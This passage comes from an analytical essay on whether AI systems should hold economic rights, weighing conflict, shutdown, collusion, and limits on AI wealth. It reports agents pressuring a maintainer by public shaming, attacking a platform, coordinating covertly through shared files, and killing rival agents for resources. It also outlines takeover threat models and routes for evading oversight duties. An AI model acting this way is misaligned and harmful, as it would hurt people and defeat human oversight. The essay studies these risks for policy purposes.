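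A smaller case shows that an AI system can also pressure people without using money. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, apparently to shame him into changing his mind. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

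These incidents make it harder to say which class today's systems belong to. Salib and Goldstein class them as low-power, but their example, GPT-4, dates from 2023. OpenAI did not have reliable control of its agents during the Hugging Face attack, since it traced the attack to them only after it was over. But OpenAI then contained them, and no system in these incidents is known to have permanently escaped human control. The most capable systems seem to be near the border between low and moderate power. They are much closer to moderate power in computer attacks than in anything that requires factories or staff.

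Rights would probably add little to the harm that such systems could do through hacking. Attacks cost little in AISI's tests, and the agents in these cases used computers and accounts that people had already given them. Most of the extra danger from rights is in projects that take years, for which a system might need money, its own chips, paid workers and a legal identity.

This matters for the expected loss because *w* might rise even without rights, as developers build stronger models. The more AI systems can do without economic resources, the less danger economic rights add. Suppose *w* would reach 0.6 without rights and 1 with them. If conflict was 20% likely without rights, rights would have to bring that below 12% to lower the expected loss, instead of below the 6% in the table.

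The incidents also suggest that rights might prevent less conflict than the attack game implies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They do not seem to have been defending themselves against deletion or trying to get rich, so it is unclear why economic rights would have stopped them. Trade also deters a system from destroying its customers more reliably than it deters harm that leaves most of them in business. For example, an AI system with savings might sabotage a rival's power supply if it expected to keep the crime secret, and then go on trading as before.

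### Whether people could still shut systems down

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, opposes AI rights because he thinks they would take away the most important safeguard, the ability to shut AI systems down. In a *Guardian* interview reported in Landymore's *Drive to Survive*, he warned that AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* quotes other remarks in which he compares AI systems to an alien species that turns out to have bad intentions towards us, and asks whether we would offer the aliens citizenship or defend our lives.

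The comparison assumes that people know the aliens are hostile. The intentions of AI systems are uncertain, and economic rights are meant to make attacking humans less attractive to them. For a similar reason, governments often allow trade with countries they distrust.

Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino argued in *Science* in 2025 that if a class of AI systems proved dangerous, a legal right to survival might leave people little room to shut it down. They compared this to nuclear disarmament, which is already hard, even though nobody believes the bombs have a right to exist. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* agrees that such a right could interfere with safety, but adds that refusing it could make a misaligned system less willing to cooperate. It also points out that refusing the right would not remove the danger, because a system could come to protect itself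 for other reasons.

Alexander and Simon (2026) give the most detailed legal reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even if it recognised some future AI systems as natural persons with a right to continued existence, a much stronger status than economic rights. Courts regularly balance one person's rights against another's, and they would have to weigh a system's right to exist against people's right to protection from catastrophe.

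Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system but stores its weights and current state so that people can restart it later. A kill-switch deletes it. They think the law might prevent permanent deletion, but that suspension would be lawful in nearly every situation that matters for safety, and might be enough. Suspending a system with rights would take more paperwork than switching off a piece of property, but they think this would be a small burden if that system accepted suspension and one without rights fought it.

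This shows that rights and shutdown can coexist in law, which Bengio's main concern calls into question, but it does not show that people would act in time. Police can arrest a suspect before a trial, and a court could similarly allow an emergency suspension before any hearing. But a rich system could hire lawyers to challenge each suspension, and officials who had lost a few cases might hesitate the next time. Suspension also would not stop copies that people cannot find.

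Salib and Goldstein ask for less than the status that Bengio rejects. The rights they propose do not include a general right to survive, and a government could still suspend a dangerous system after a fair hearing. But economic rights are hard to separate entirely from a right to survive, because a system that expects deletion has little reason to save or to protect future trade. Suspension fits economic rights better than deletion does, since a suspended system could hope to use its money again.

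### Who would pay for the harm

In 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, started a public argument about accountability by sending Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations". Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes these as companies that AI agents or robots would own and run, without needing human shareholders. Lopušek says the bill itself is more modest, because it still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable.

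The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies run by AI systems would leave no human to hold accountable, and that the threat of prison, which deters human executives, would not deter a machine. Milei replied that legal personhood would make AI systems easier to govern, because the authorities could then monitor and fine them, seize their assets, or dissolve them. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if an AI system owns property, a court can punish it by taking some of that property, in proportion to the offence.

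Milei's argument works best for rich systems with a long future. A court can't seize anything from a system with no assets. Harari also warned, according to Lopušek, that bankruptcy would be like death to an AI company, which would probably do almost anything to avoid it. Competition between copies could make bankruptcy common, so economic rights might produce a few rich systems with a great deal to lose and many others with little left to lose.

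People might also protect themselves by blaming an AI system for something they set in motion, which Truthdig calls "responsibility laundering". Someone could put a risky business in an AI system's name, take out the profits, and leave victims to sue a system that has no money. This would add to the risk even if no AI system ever wanted to attack anyone, and the attack game leaves it out because it treats humans as a single player. Limited companies already raise the same problem, and courts sometimes make their owners pay. The problem is therefore a reason to keep people liable as well as a reason to hesitate over AI rights.

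### Taking rights back

If rights turned out to be a mistake, humans might be unable to withdraw them. Salib and Goldstein call this the best argument they can think of against granting rights early. Once AI systems had become a normal part of business, people who depended on them would resist any attempt to remove them. Salib and Goldstein are not very worried, because they expect that people would withdraw rights only after AI systems had done something terrifying, such as a failed attempt to seize power. They think the public would then unite against the systems, and the law would not prevent the withdrawal.

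This reply assumes that the AI systems attack and fail. A system that met the three dangerous conditions would have reason to wait until it could win, so its first attack might succeed. If AI systems gained power gradually, there might be no single event to unite people, and the systems would have years to lobby. Critics could accept Salib and Goldstein's account of how people respond to a failed coup and still fear the loss of control.

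Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AI almost any rights, including the right to run companies without people, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They expect pressure for more rights to grow as AI systems become more capable, seem more human and spread further through society. As an early sign, they report that Delaware is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run entirely.

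The history of corporations gives some support to the argument that granting some rights leads to others. Early American states often limited a corporation's purpose, lifespan and capital, and legislatures later dropped most of these limits. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that corporations may spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. But corporations still cannot vote, and governments still tax, regulate and dissolve them. Rights can spread further than their first supporters intended, but the first ones do not necessarily lead to all the others.

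Salib and Goldstein's argument also involves a trade-off over how easily people can withdraw economic rights. An AI system has less reason to trust rights that are easy to withdraw, and so less reason to prefer trade to attack, but if people cannot withdraw the rights, a mistake may be permanent. Rights that a court could suspend only after proof of serious wrongdoing would ease this tension, because an honest system could expect to keep its property. However, the court could not suspend the rights of a system that became too powerful without breaking any rule.

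### Granting rights early or late

Salib and Goldstein think it is better to grant rights too early than too late. The latest safe date is when the first system reaches moderate power, but people may not recognise that moment. They therefore suggest granting rights as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them. Many states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and current AI systems sometimes make them too. Salib and Goldstein's examples include a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

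The main advantage of granting rights early is that giving up AI systems' unpaid work could be a costly signal of peaceful intent, meaning a sacrifice that only a sincere party would make. Salib and Goldstein add that trade with weak systems might be more profitable than forced labour. Granting rights would then cost people nothing, but would still show that people had reason to cooperate.

The signal matters only when trade is somewhat better than attack, but not overwhelmingly so. Suppose the signal lowers a system's estimate of the chance of a human attack from 40% to 20%. If long-run trade is worth 5,500 in the trading game, the system should trade only if that chance is below a third, so the signal changes its choice from attack to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, the system should trade at either estimate, and if it is worth 5,001, the system should attack at either estimate.

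It is also unclear which systems would receive the signal. The weak systems that got the first rights would probably be obsolete by the time dangerous ones appeared. A later system could learn from the record that people had kept their promises, but it might reasonably suspect that they did so because weak systems posed no threat. The signal would be more convincing if people kept respecting AI property after it had become valuable and had begun to worry them.

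Granting AI systems rights early also gives their wealth longer to grow. In the fast-growth case, starting ten years earlier makes the ratio of AI-held wealth to other wealth about 12 times as large at any later date. Weak systems may be unable to earn such high returns. But if they could save and pass their savings to stronger successors, the first moderate-power systems might already be rich when people began to fear them. Salib and Goldstein treat early rights as low-risk because weak systems would stay under human control. That is a fair assumption about the weak systems, but not about whoever inherits their money.

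## Conflict and coordination among many AI systems that own property

The models of trade and war treat AI systems as a single party. If many separate systems held economic rights, they could rob, threaten and fight each other, so each would want protection from other AI systems as well as from people. Guive argues that this need for protection would help protect people too. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Guive's does not require AI systems to want human labour.

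### Property as mutual protection

Alaska has about $1 trillion of property, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. Guive grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would make everyone's property less safe. Afterward, 48 states could do the same to another state. People who feared this would stop working and investing, which would leave little to buy with the seized wealth.

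On this view, respect for property is a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect others to follow it. It does not depend on affection, shared values, trade or equal strength. An AI system with no use for human workers would still hold its savings under the same rules as people do. If it helped rob people, it would show other AI systems that those rules can change. Guive thinks this could restrain even a system that wanted to own everything, as long as it could not win alone.

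Guive's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and abolished private trade. By 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth of what it had before the First World War, and Lenin brought private trade back. But the civil war did much of the damage, and the Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, whereas AI systems might rob only humans.

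The strength of this protection depends on how much a seizure would frighten the AI systems that took part. Suppose they could take all human property undamaged and share it in proportion to what each already owns. Let *h* be human wealth divided by AI wealth, so that the seizure multiplies each system's wealth by 1 + *h*. Afterwards, each system faces an extra chance *x* each year of losing everything to a later seizure. If it discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, a safe income of 1 a year is worth 1/*r* today, and an income with this risk is worth only 1/(*r* + *x*). The seizure leaves each system worse off if

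(1 + h) / (r + x) < 1 / r

which simplifies to *x* > *r* × *h*. The table uses a discount rate of 5%.

| AI systems' share of all wealth | What the seizure adds to each system's wealth | Extra yearly risk needed to deter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.05% |

Fear of setting a precedent is a weak deterrent while humans own most of the wealth, because there is so much to take, but AI systems would probably be too weak to take it then. Once humans own a tenth or less of the wealth, a small extra risk is enough to deter AI systems from taking it. Guive's argument therefore seems most useful later, when people are relatively poor and can no longer defend themselves, provided that robbing them would make AI owners feel less safe.

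### What could replace general property rights

Guive considers three other rules that AI systems might settle on: one superintelligent system owns everything, only systems with superhuman coordination can own property, or only AI systems can own property.

Guive accepts that his argument fails if one system pulls far ahead, because a system that can defeat everybody by itself need not fear being robbed later. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at only 5 to 10%, because research would have to keep accelerating with a nearly fixed supply of chips and with training data that the systems produced themselves. He expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, since they are superhuman at some tasks and clumsy at others, and to have inherited its property rules by the time human work is obsolete. The percentage is a personal judgement, and it doesn't cover other ways one system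 could pull ahead, such as buying most of the chips.

The idea that better coordinators might ignore everyone else's property draws on how people treat animals. Guive borrows a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot talk to them. Ants could clean pipes, for example, if people could explain the job and agree on a price with them. AI systems, unlike ants, can talk to people. Guive also points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not rob him. But police who are stronger than Amazon protect the ice cream seller, and he would be less safe if Amazon ran the police.

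### A rule that excludes only humans

A rule that only AI systems may own property would be hard for AI systems to mistake for a threat to owners in general. An AI system can lose its money or fall behind newer models, but it cannot become human. Each system could therefore learn little about its own risk from a seizure of human property, and *x* would be small.

Guive replies that most of the ways to divide a population never lead to war, and that AI systems might ally with people against other alliances of AI systems and people. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would give them a common grievance and make the division between them and humans more obvious. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as when Haiti's first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

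Governments have several times robbed one identifiable group and left other owners secure. Guive discusses the Cherokees, many of whom had taken up settled farming under Thomas Jefferson's policy. Andrew Jackson's government then forced them off their land to what is now Oklahoma. Guive considers this a mistake, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became harder to end. But American landowners did not conclude that they would be next. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the new owners' titles were safe.

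In South Africa, a 1913 law barred black people from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country, and later about 13%. White owners' property stayed secure, and the system lasted until 1991. It ended partly because black workers could strike and foreign governments imposed sanctions. People whose work nobody needed could not exert pressure by striking, and there might be no outside power to help them.

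Other cases support Guive's argument better. Czechoslovakia confiscated the property of about three million Germans after the Second World War, and within a few years a communist government had taken most other private businesses. Uganda's economy shrank after Idi Amin expelled the country's Asian minority in 1972 and gave their firms to soldiers and supporters. But much of that loss came from expelling the people who knew how to run the firms, and AI systems would avoid it if they already managed the firms.

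These cases show that such a line can hold for generations if the insiders are sure which side they are on, but they do not show how often it does. Guive's own exception is Tasmania, where British settlers killed or removed nearly all of the native population in the nineteenth century. He thinks AI systems would be most likely to do something similar if a separate and much stronger AI society suddenly met human society. Conquerors elsewhere often left some property alone. Several Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands through British rule.

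Mixed ownership would make excluding humans more expensive. If AI systems held shares alongside people, lent them money and sold them insurance, cancelling human property rights would also disrupt many of the AI systems' own financial claims. A company that owned its own power plants and factories, and dealt only with other AI companies, would lose little from such a cancellation.

AI systems might also take human land without breaking any rule that protects the AI systems themselves. Between 1604 and 1914 the British Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. Many villagers who had grazed animals on the land by custom, but had no legal title, received nothing, while landowners' rights became clearer and more secure. AI systems with enough political influence could similarly support a high land tax that applied equally to everyone. People who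 only lived on their land would then have to sell it to owners who used theirs for data centres.

### Enforcing a deal against humans

AI systems that planned to rob people would have to agree on who took the risks, how to divide the property and how to stop the winners from robbing each other next. They would face the same commitment problem as countries, and being more rational would not remove it. Guive doubts that they could solve it by showing each other their source code, because neural networks are opaque even to the AI systems built on them.

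He takes the idea of a treaty bot more seriously. This is an AI system that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. However, one party could secretly build in a back door, and a less capable party might be unable to inspect the bot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) similarly reports that methods for AI agents to read or simulate each other before making a deal have found no practical use, though they work in theory.

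If treaty bots did work, they would undermine Guive's argument. An AI system that owns property has reason to fear the robbing of people only if it might be robbed next, and a reliable enforcer could guarantee that no AI system ever would be. In the formula, *x* would fall to almost zero. People could join such a treaty while AI systems still needed their consent, but they would be less capable than the other parties and unable to inspect the enforcer.

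Groups can also collude without perfect guarantees. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and they seldom fought each other over it in the following decades. No court could enforce these rules, but each government expected to gain more from Africa than from a war with its rivals.

AI systems already coordinate against customers in small ways. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, after which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to Hammond and colleagues. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), language-model agents with competing profit goals have divided up markets in experiments, and curbing collusion required strict enforcement. Most of these markets had only two agents. The agents in Andon Labs' vending competition kept breaking their price agreements,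 so collusion is not guaranteed.

A plot against people would probably be harder to hide if more systems took part. If each system had an independent 1% chance of warning people, a plot by ten systems would leak about 10% of the time, and a plot by a hundred about 63% of the time. Petrol stations can raise prices together without meeting in secret, but AI systems would find it hard to seize the world's property without planning it together.

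### Arms, extortion and bystanders

AI systems might respect human property and still fight over each other's. Hirshleifer's model, in which rivals compete for output by spending on fighting, extends easily to *n* equally rich systems. Suppose courts protect a fraction θ of what each system produces and the rest is open to seizure. Each system then does best by spending this share of its wealth on fighting:

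(1 − θ) × (n − 1) / n

| Number of systems | Share spent on fighting, no courts | Share spent on fighting, courts protect 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% |

In the model, splitting the same wealth among more systems increases arms spending, because each has more of other systems' output to win and less of its own to protect. Courts matter much more than the number of rivals, and ten systems with good courts spend far less on fighting than two with none. The model overstates the waste because it leaves out peaceful deals, but it shows why AI systems might want a court even if they did not care about justice.

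Whether this spending endangers people depends on what it buys. If a system repairs flaws in widely used software to keep its rivals out, it also makes people safer. But if it collects such flaws for later attacks, it could use them against a hospital as easily as against a rival.

Rich systems could also extort money from each other, for example by threatening to cut a competitor's power supply. Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make binding commitments helps extortionists as well as honest traders. Victims are more willing to pay a ransom for their data if the hacker can guarantee to restore it. A threat is also more convincing if nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear response if its leaders could no longer give the order. If two AI systems had automatic threats of this kind, one false alarm could start a conflict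 that the people nearby would have no way to stop.

People could suffer badly in a conflict between AI systems, even if they had no part in it, because both use the same power grids, networks and ports. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world, and most of its victims had nothing to do with the war there. It halted much of the shipping company Maersk's business and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to the White House.

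Enforceable contracts would let AI systems settle many disputes using fewer resources. Two systems that needed the same electricity could sign a contract to share it, and each could sue if the other took too much. One-sided promises are less useful. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate, cites a proof that one-sided promises of payment cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore has each agent propose a contract for the whole group, and the agents vote on which to adopt.

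Courts would help least in the most important disputes, those involving wealthy AI systems. A judge can seize a small AI company's bank account, but may be unable to enforce a ruling against a system with its own power plants and private security. The protected fraction θ could therefore fall as AI systems grew richer, and arms spending would rise with their wealth.

### Ownership of weights and compute

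*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes that AI systems should legally own their weights and the compute they need to exist, and that deleting one should be a crime. Sekatskaya expects this to protect AI systems from each other as well as from people. A rival that copied or erased a system's weights would break the law. If one system tried to take over, people and the other AI systems would share an interest in stopping it, and AI police would be fast enough to do so.

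Ownership would remove one reason for arms spending, since a system with a legal remedy has less need to guard its weights by force. But Sekatskaya wants these property rights to be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A court could then fine a system but could not take the processors it ran on, however much damage it had done. People would also lose much of their power to shut the system down.

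AI systems that own property might each leave it to the others to stop an attacker. Suppose stopping the attacker costs $10 and saves each of ten systems $3. Together they would save $30, but no system would gain by paying the whole cost itself. Taxes could pay for a common police force, as they do in human societies. But AI police with no particular loyalty to humans would have more reason to stop an attack on these systems than one that threatened only humans.

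Sekatskaya answers that AI systems need people to run power grids, chip factories and courts, so attacking people would endanger the attacker too. This is a good reason for AI systems to keep the peace while they depend on people. She accepts that robots might eventually do this work, but argues that a war would still carry needless risks. That argument is weaker once AI systems can win with few losses.

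### Experiments with competing agents

Several experiments let language models compete for resources, but none lets them both own property and take disputes to court. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), a study from the University of Tokyo and the company Alternative Machine, put agents on a grid where they used up energy at every step and died when it ran out. The agents could share energy or kill another agent and take its energy.

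In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami told the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

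Masumori and Ikegami take the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct. The evidence is weak, because the percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which implies about six trials per condition, and adding one sentence to the prompt changed the results a great deal. The study suggests that some models will attack another agent for its resources when their own are running out and the rules allow it, and that models differ widely in this.

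*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a setting where theft was impossible. Each agent had to rebuild a computer program from a working copy and its documentation, with a private deadline and a budget of credits. They all needed the same machine to run and test their code. Before each session they bid for time on it, exchanged private messages and voted on the order, and a scheduler then assigned the slots. An agent could not use the machine outside its slot.

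In more than 1,500 runs with eight models, agents often built reputations, returned favours and kept earlier promises even when they would have gained by breaking them. The newest models did this most, and they did it only when they could remember earlier tasks. Some agents also formed coalitions that kept others off the machine. Agents with larger starting budgets won more at first, but their advantage did not last.

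The contrast fits the idea that secure rules encourage cooperation, but the models and tasks also differed, and so did the stakes, since being late with a program is much less serious than running out of energy and dying.

Agents do worse when they must protect a shared resource without an outside enforcer. Hammond and colleagues report on GovSim, in which groups of agents fished a lake, grazed a pasture or limited pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In a war game in which AI controlled eight countries, all five models tested escalated conflicts, and arms races began even from neutral starting conditions. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

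In Akkil, Kokku and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), agents lived in simulated towns for 15 days and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. A vote could redistribute credits or delete an agent. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. Some towns settled into stable government, while at least one lost its entire population. Models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Each condition had only one town, so chance could explain some of the differences.

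Predicting AI behaviour from experiments on people is also risky. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 models with people, who cooperate in 20 to 50% of prisoner's dilemmas. Every model either cooperated far more often than people or never cooperated. A market of AI owners might therefore be unusually peaceful or violent, depending on the models in it.

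### One rich system, many systems or many copies

If a single system held all AI-owned wealth, no other AI owner could threaten it, so the restraint Guive describes would not apply. Dividing the wealth among ten independent systems would restore that restraint, but it would also create ten possible attackers.

Suppose each system has a 10% chance of wanting to attack people. Some attacks, such as releasing a dangerous computer worm, might need only a tenth of the wealth. Others, such as taking over the world, might need more than half.

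| Who owns the wealth | Chance of an attack that any one owner can make | Chance of a takeover that needs six of ten shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system | 10% | 10% |
| Ten independent systems | 65% | 0.015% |
| Ten copies with the same goals | 10% | 10% |

Splitting up AI wealth protects people well against harms that take a lot of money, but it would do little to prevent cheap ones, such as computer attacks, and might enable more attackers to try them.

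The very low estimate for a takeover assumes that the systems are independent. But developers use similar data and training methods, and sometimes build on the same open-weight model, so their systems could share flaws. If there were a 1% chance that a shared flaw would make all ten attack together, the chance of a takeover would rise to about 1%, nearly 70 times as high. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the systems could recruit each other.

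Copies of one system are less likely to fight each other if they share a goal. Two copies that want to find prime numbers do not care which of them finds the next one. But if each copy wants money in its own account, they are rivals like any other traders. Even then, they might cooperate because they reason alike. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a near-copy of itself, since the copy will probably make the same choice. The same reasoning could help copies avoid war with each other and join in attacking people.

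The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how readily similar agents can coordinate without owning anything or having a court. Kumar and colleagues recount that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. The agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed each other to keep their commitments.

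The law would have to decide whether a copy of an AI system is a new owner. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) simulates three possibilities: a copy can be an independent supplier, extra capacity for the original under a licence, or one of several successors that divide the original's position and take on some of its obligations. If every copy counted as an independent owner, a single system could split its wealth among a thousand accounts and look like a competitive market to outsiders.

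## Ways to limit what AI wealth can be used for

An AI system can also get around any limit on what one account may buy by splitting its wealth among a thousand accounts. Such limits are hard to design even if no system does this, because Salib and Goldstein's leading example of payment is compute, the resource that turns most directly into capability. A payment that a system can't turn into power is safer for people, but it may be worth less to the system, which then has less reason to avoid conflict.

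Suppose an AI system will do a job for $100 of compute that it can use for anything, including dangerous purposes. Its customers instead offer compute that it may use only to search for primes. The system values this compute half as much, so they have to pay it $200 worth. If a tenth of the restricted compute leaks into dangerous uses, the system has $20 of compute for those uses, compared with up to $100 without the restriction. If 60% leaks, it has $120, which is more than it could have had without the restriction. In general, a restriction makes the payment safer only if the fraction that leaks is smaller than the fraction of its value to the system that compute keeps when restricted, which is one half in this example.

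A system that wants primes could meet this condition, but one that wants power would value only the part of the restricted compute that leaks. Its customers would have to keep paying until the leaked part was worth $100 again.

### Duties and disclosure

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law recognize an AI system's property and contracts only if the system does not use its wealth to become more dangerous. The table lists the main duties they suggest, with some likely ways around each.

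| Duty | What it would prevent | A way around it | Cost to cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No self-improvement without human oversight | Buying training or research that raises the system's own abilities | Pay an outside laboratory to build a "different" successor | The system falls behind newer rivals and earns less |
| No training for valuable tasks that people still do better | Losing the need for human workers | Pick up the skill during permitted work | People pay more for those services |
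| No investment in weapons | Direct use of force | Buy drones, laboratory equipment or software flaws through an ordinary business | Small, since few peaceful goals need weapons |
| No investment in political influence | Changing the laws that contain the other duties | Buy a newspaper, or build a factory in a legislator's district | The system cannot defend its property against a hostile legislature |

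The last drawback could be serious. Salib and Goldstein note that a government might tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became trivial, and systems without political rights could do little about it. They are somewhat reassured that foreign companies and immigrants usually keep their property even though they often cannot vote, because governments that took it would lose the benefits of trade.

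Duties do little good if nobody can tell when an AI system breaks them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems might have to report to regulators, as public companies do, log what they use their compute for, and hand over copies of their weights. They would also deny AI systems a general right to privacy, because a system could use it to develop new abilities in secret, and people who could not judge the system's strength would find it harder to reach a compromise with it.

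An inspector could check a compute log by repeating a random sample of the work. If a system has disguised 100 of the logged jobs and the inspector repeats 1% of the log, the chance of catching at least one disguised job is about 63%. But this check misses any work done on processors outside the log. It also can't show the work's purpose, since a search for flaws in a power company's software looks much the same whether the system means to fix or exploit them.

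Disclosure also weakens the AI system. A regulator with a copy of the weights could look for ways to defeat the system, or a thief could steal the copy. A system that already feared an attack might therefore refuse to disclose anything, even if it had nothing to hide.

### Fines for gaining power

Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty for a breach on how useful the breach was to a system trying to become ungovernable. They argue that the courts' usual approach of setting damages by the harm done would fail here, because a system that secretly buys processors for a later attack has not yet harmed anyone.

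Suppose an AI system buys processors in breach of the rules. They raise its chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, and it values success at $10 billion, so the breach is worth $100 million to it. If inspectors catch one such breach in four, and the system keeps the advantage even when caught, the fine must be more than $400 million to deter it, but a fine based on the harm done so far would be close to zero.

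A system that owns $50 million cannot pay a $400 million penalty, so the court would need other penalties. It could confiscate the system's processors or ban the system from certain markets, as a dishonest lawyer is disbarred. The court would also have to act while it was still stronger than the system.

Very large fines could discourage honest trade if courts made mistakes. Salib and Goldstein reply that harsh penalties burden unusually competent actors less, because they find it easy to obey. Competence helps an AI system avoid accidental breaches but doesn't protect it from false accusations. A 1% chance of being wrongly fined $400 million is an expected loss of $4 million, which might be more than a small system could earn from trade.

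Tax law already contains a penalty of this kind. An American private foundation and its insiders together may not normally own more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that keeps the excess shares too long can owe a tax of 200% of their value, even if owning them has done no harm.

### Charities, banks and political donors

The US limit on foundations' shareholdings seems to work well. American foundations rarely control large companies, while in Denmark, which has no such limit, foundations control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The limit may work because shares are easy to count and someone has to vote them.

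Limits on how charities use their money are weaker. American foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but they can meet this requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing the money on. US law has barred charities from taking part in election campaigns since 1954, but ProPublica and the Texas Tribune reported in 2022 that 20 churches had apparently broken this rule over two years. Only one church is known to have lost its tax exemption for doing so, after it bought newspaper advertisements against Bill Clinton in 1992.

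How well bank rules work depends heavily on what regulators can inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators began testing every year whether the largest banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession, and those banks' capital ratios more than doubled. Banks have a poorer record of meeting their duty to watch for criminal customers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after failing for six years to automatically monitor about 92% of its transactions by value. One money launderer gave its staff gift cards worth about $57,000 to keep their help.

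An AI system that wanted to hide its identity could begin with a shell company. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails asking firms around the world to set up companies for them. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any.

Political money is just as hard to trace. American law has barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates since 1907, but they can fund groups that do not name their donors. The Brennan Center counted $1.9 billion from undisclosed sources in the 2024 federal elections. Donors can also give in other people's names. Two executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX pleaded guilty to making illegal donations in their own names with money that was not theirs, and prosecutors charged them only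 after the company had collapsed.

On this evidence, limits on owning large, visible assets would probably be easier to enforce than limits on what AI wealth is used for. A regulator could plausibly stop an AI system from owning a large data centre, which needs a building and a power supply. It would have more trouble finding out whether a customer renting processors through a shell company was an AI system, or what the system was planning.

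### Caps and taxes

A wealth cap would bar an AI system from owning more than a fixed amount, while a tax would take part of its wealth or income each year. Both would slow the growth of AI systems' overall spending power, so regulators would not have to guess which purchases were dangerous.

The tax rates might have to be high. In the fast-growth case, AI-held wealth grows at 30% a year and other wealth at 5%, and AI systems own half of all wealth after about 28 years. An annual tax that lowered the growth rate of AI-held wealth by 10 percentage points would delay this to about year 46. Stopping the AI share from growing would require a reduction of 25 points in this case and two points in the slow-growth case.

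Twelve OECD countries had a general wealth tax in 1990, but only four did in 2017, partly because the taxes raised little and rich people could move or hide their assets. An AI system could move its business abroad more easily than a person can. A cap on AI wealth would work only if regulators counted copies of a system with the same goals as one owner.

A cap removes one reason for an AI system to cooperate. Once a system reaches the cap, it gains nothing from further sales, so it would give up no future gains from trade by attacking, though it would still risk its savings. A tax leaves part of the incentive in place. In the trading game, a system with a 5% discount rate that expected to trade forever needed yearly gains worth about 5% of what it could seize to prefer trading to attacking. If a tax took half the gains, they would have to be worth about 10% before tax.

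A cap could also make humans less likely to attack first. In the two-period example of preventive war, humans would accept a large enough concession now if they knew that AI systems' later chance of winning would stay below 45%. A cap that everyone expected to last could provide some of this assurance, but a promise from the AI systems could not.

### Payment through a foundation

People could also pay particular AI systems without giving economic rights to all of them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), proposes deals with misaligned systems that hide their goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control of the future. A more capable model is likely to replace such a system soon and may not share its goals, so the system has few good alternatives to a deal.

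A developer would ask an AI system to show how it is misaligned, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to further the system's interests. The system could choose any harmless use for the donation, such as paying for computation to work out what it values or giving the money to a cause. The developer would also train the system on documents about the deal, so that copies in other conversations would know about it.

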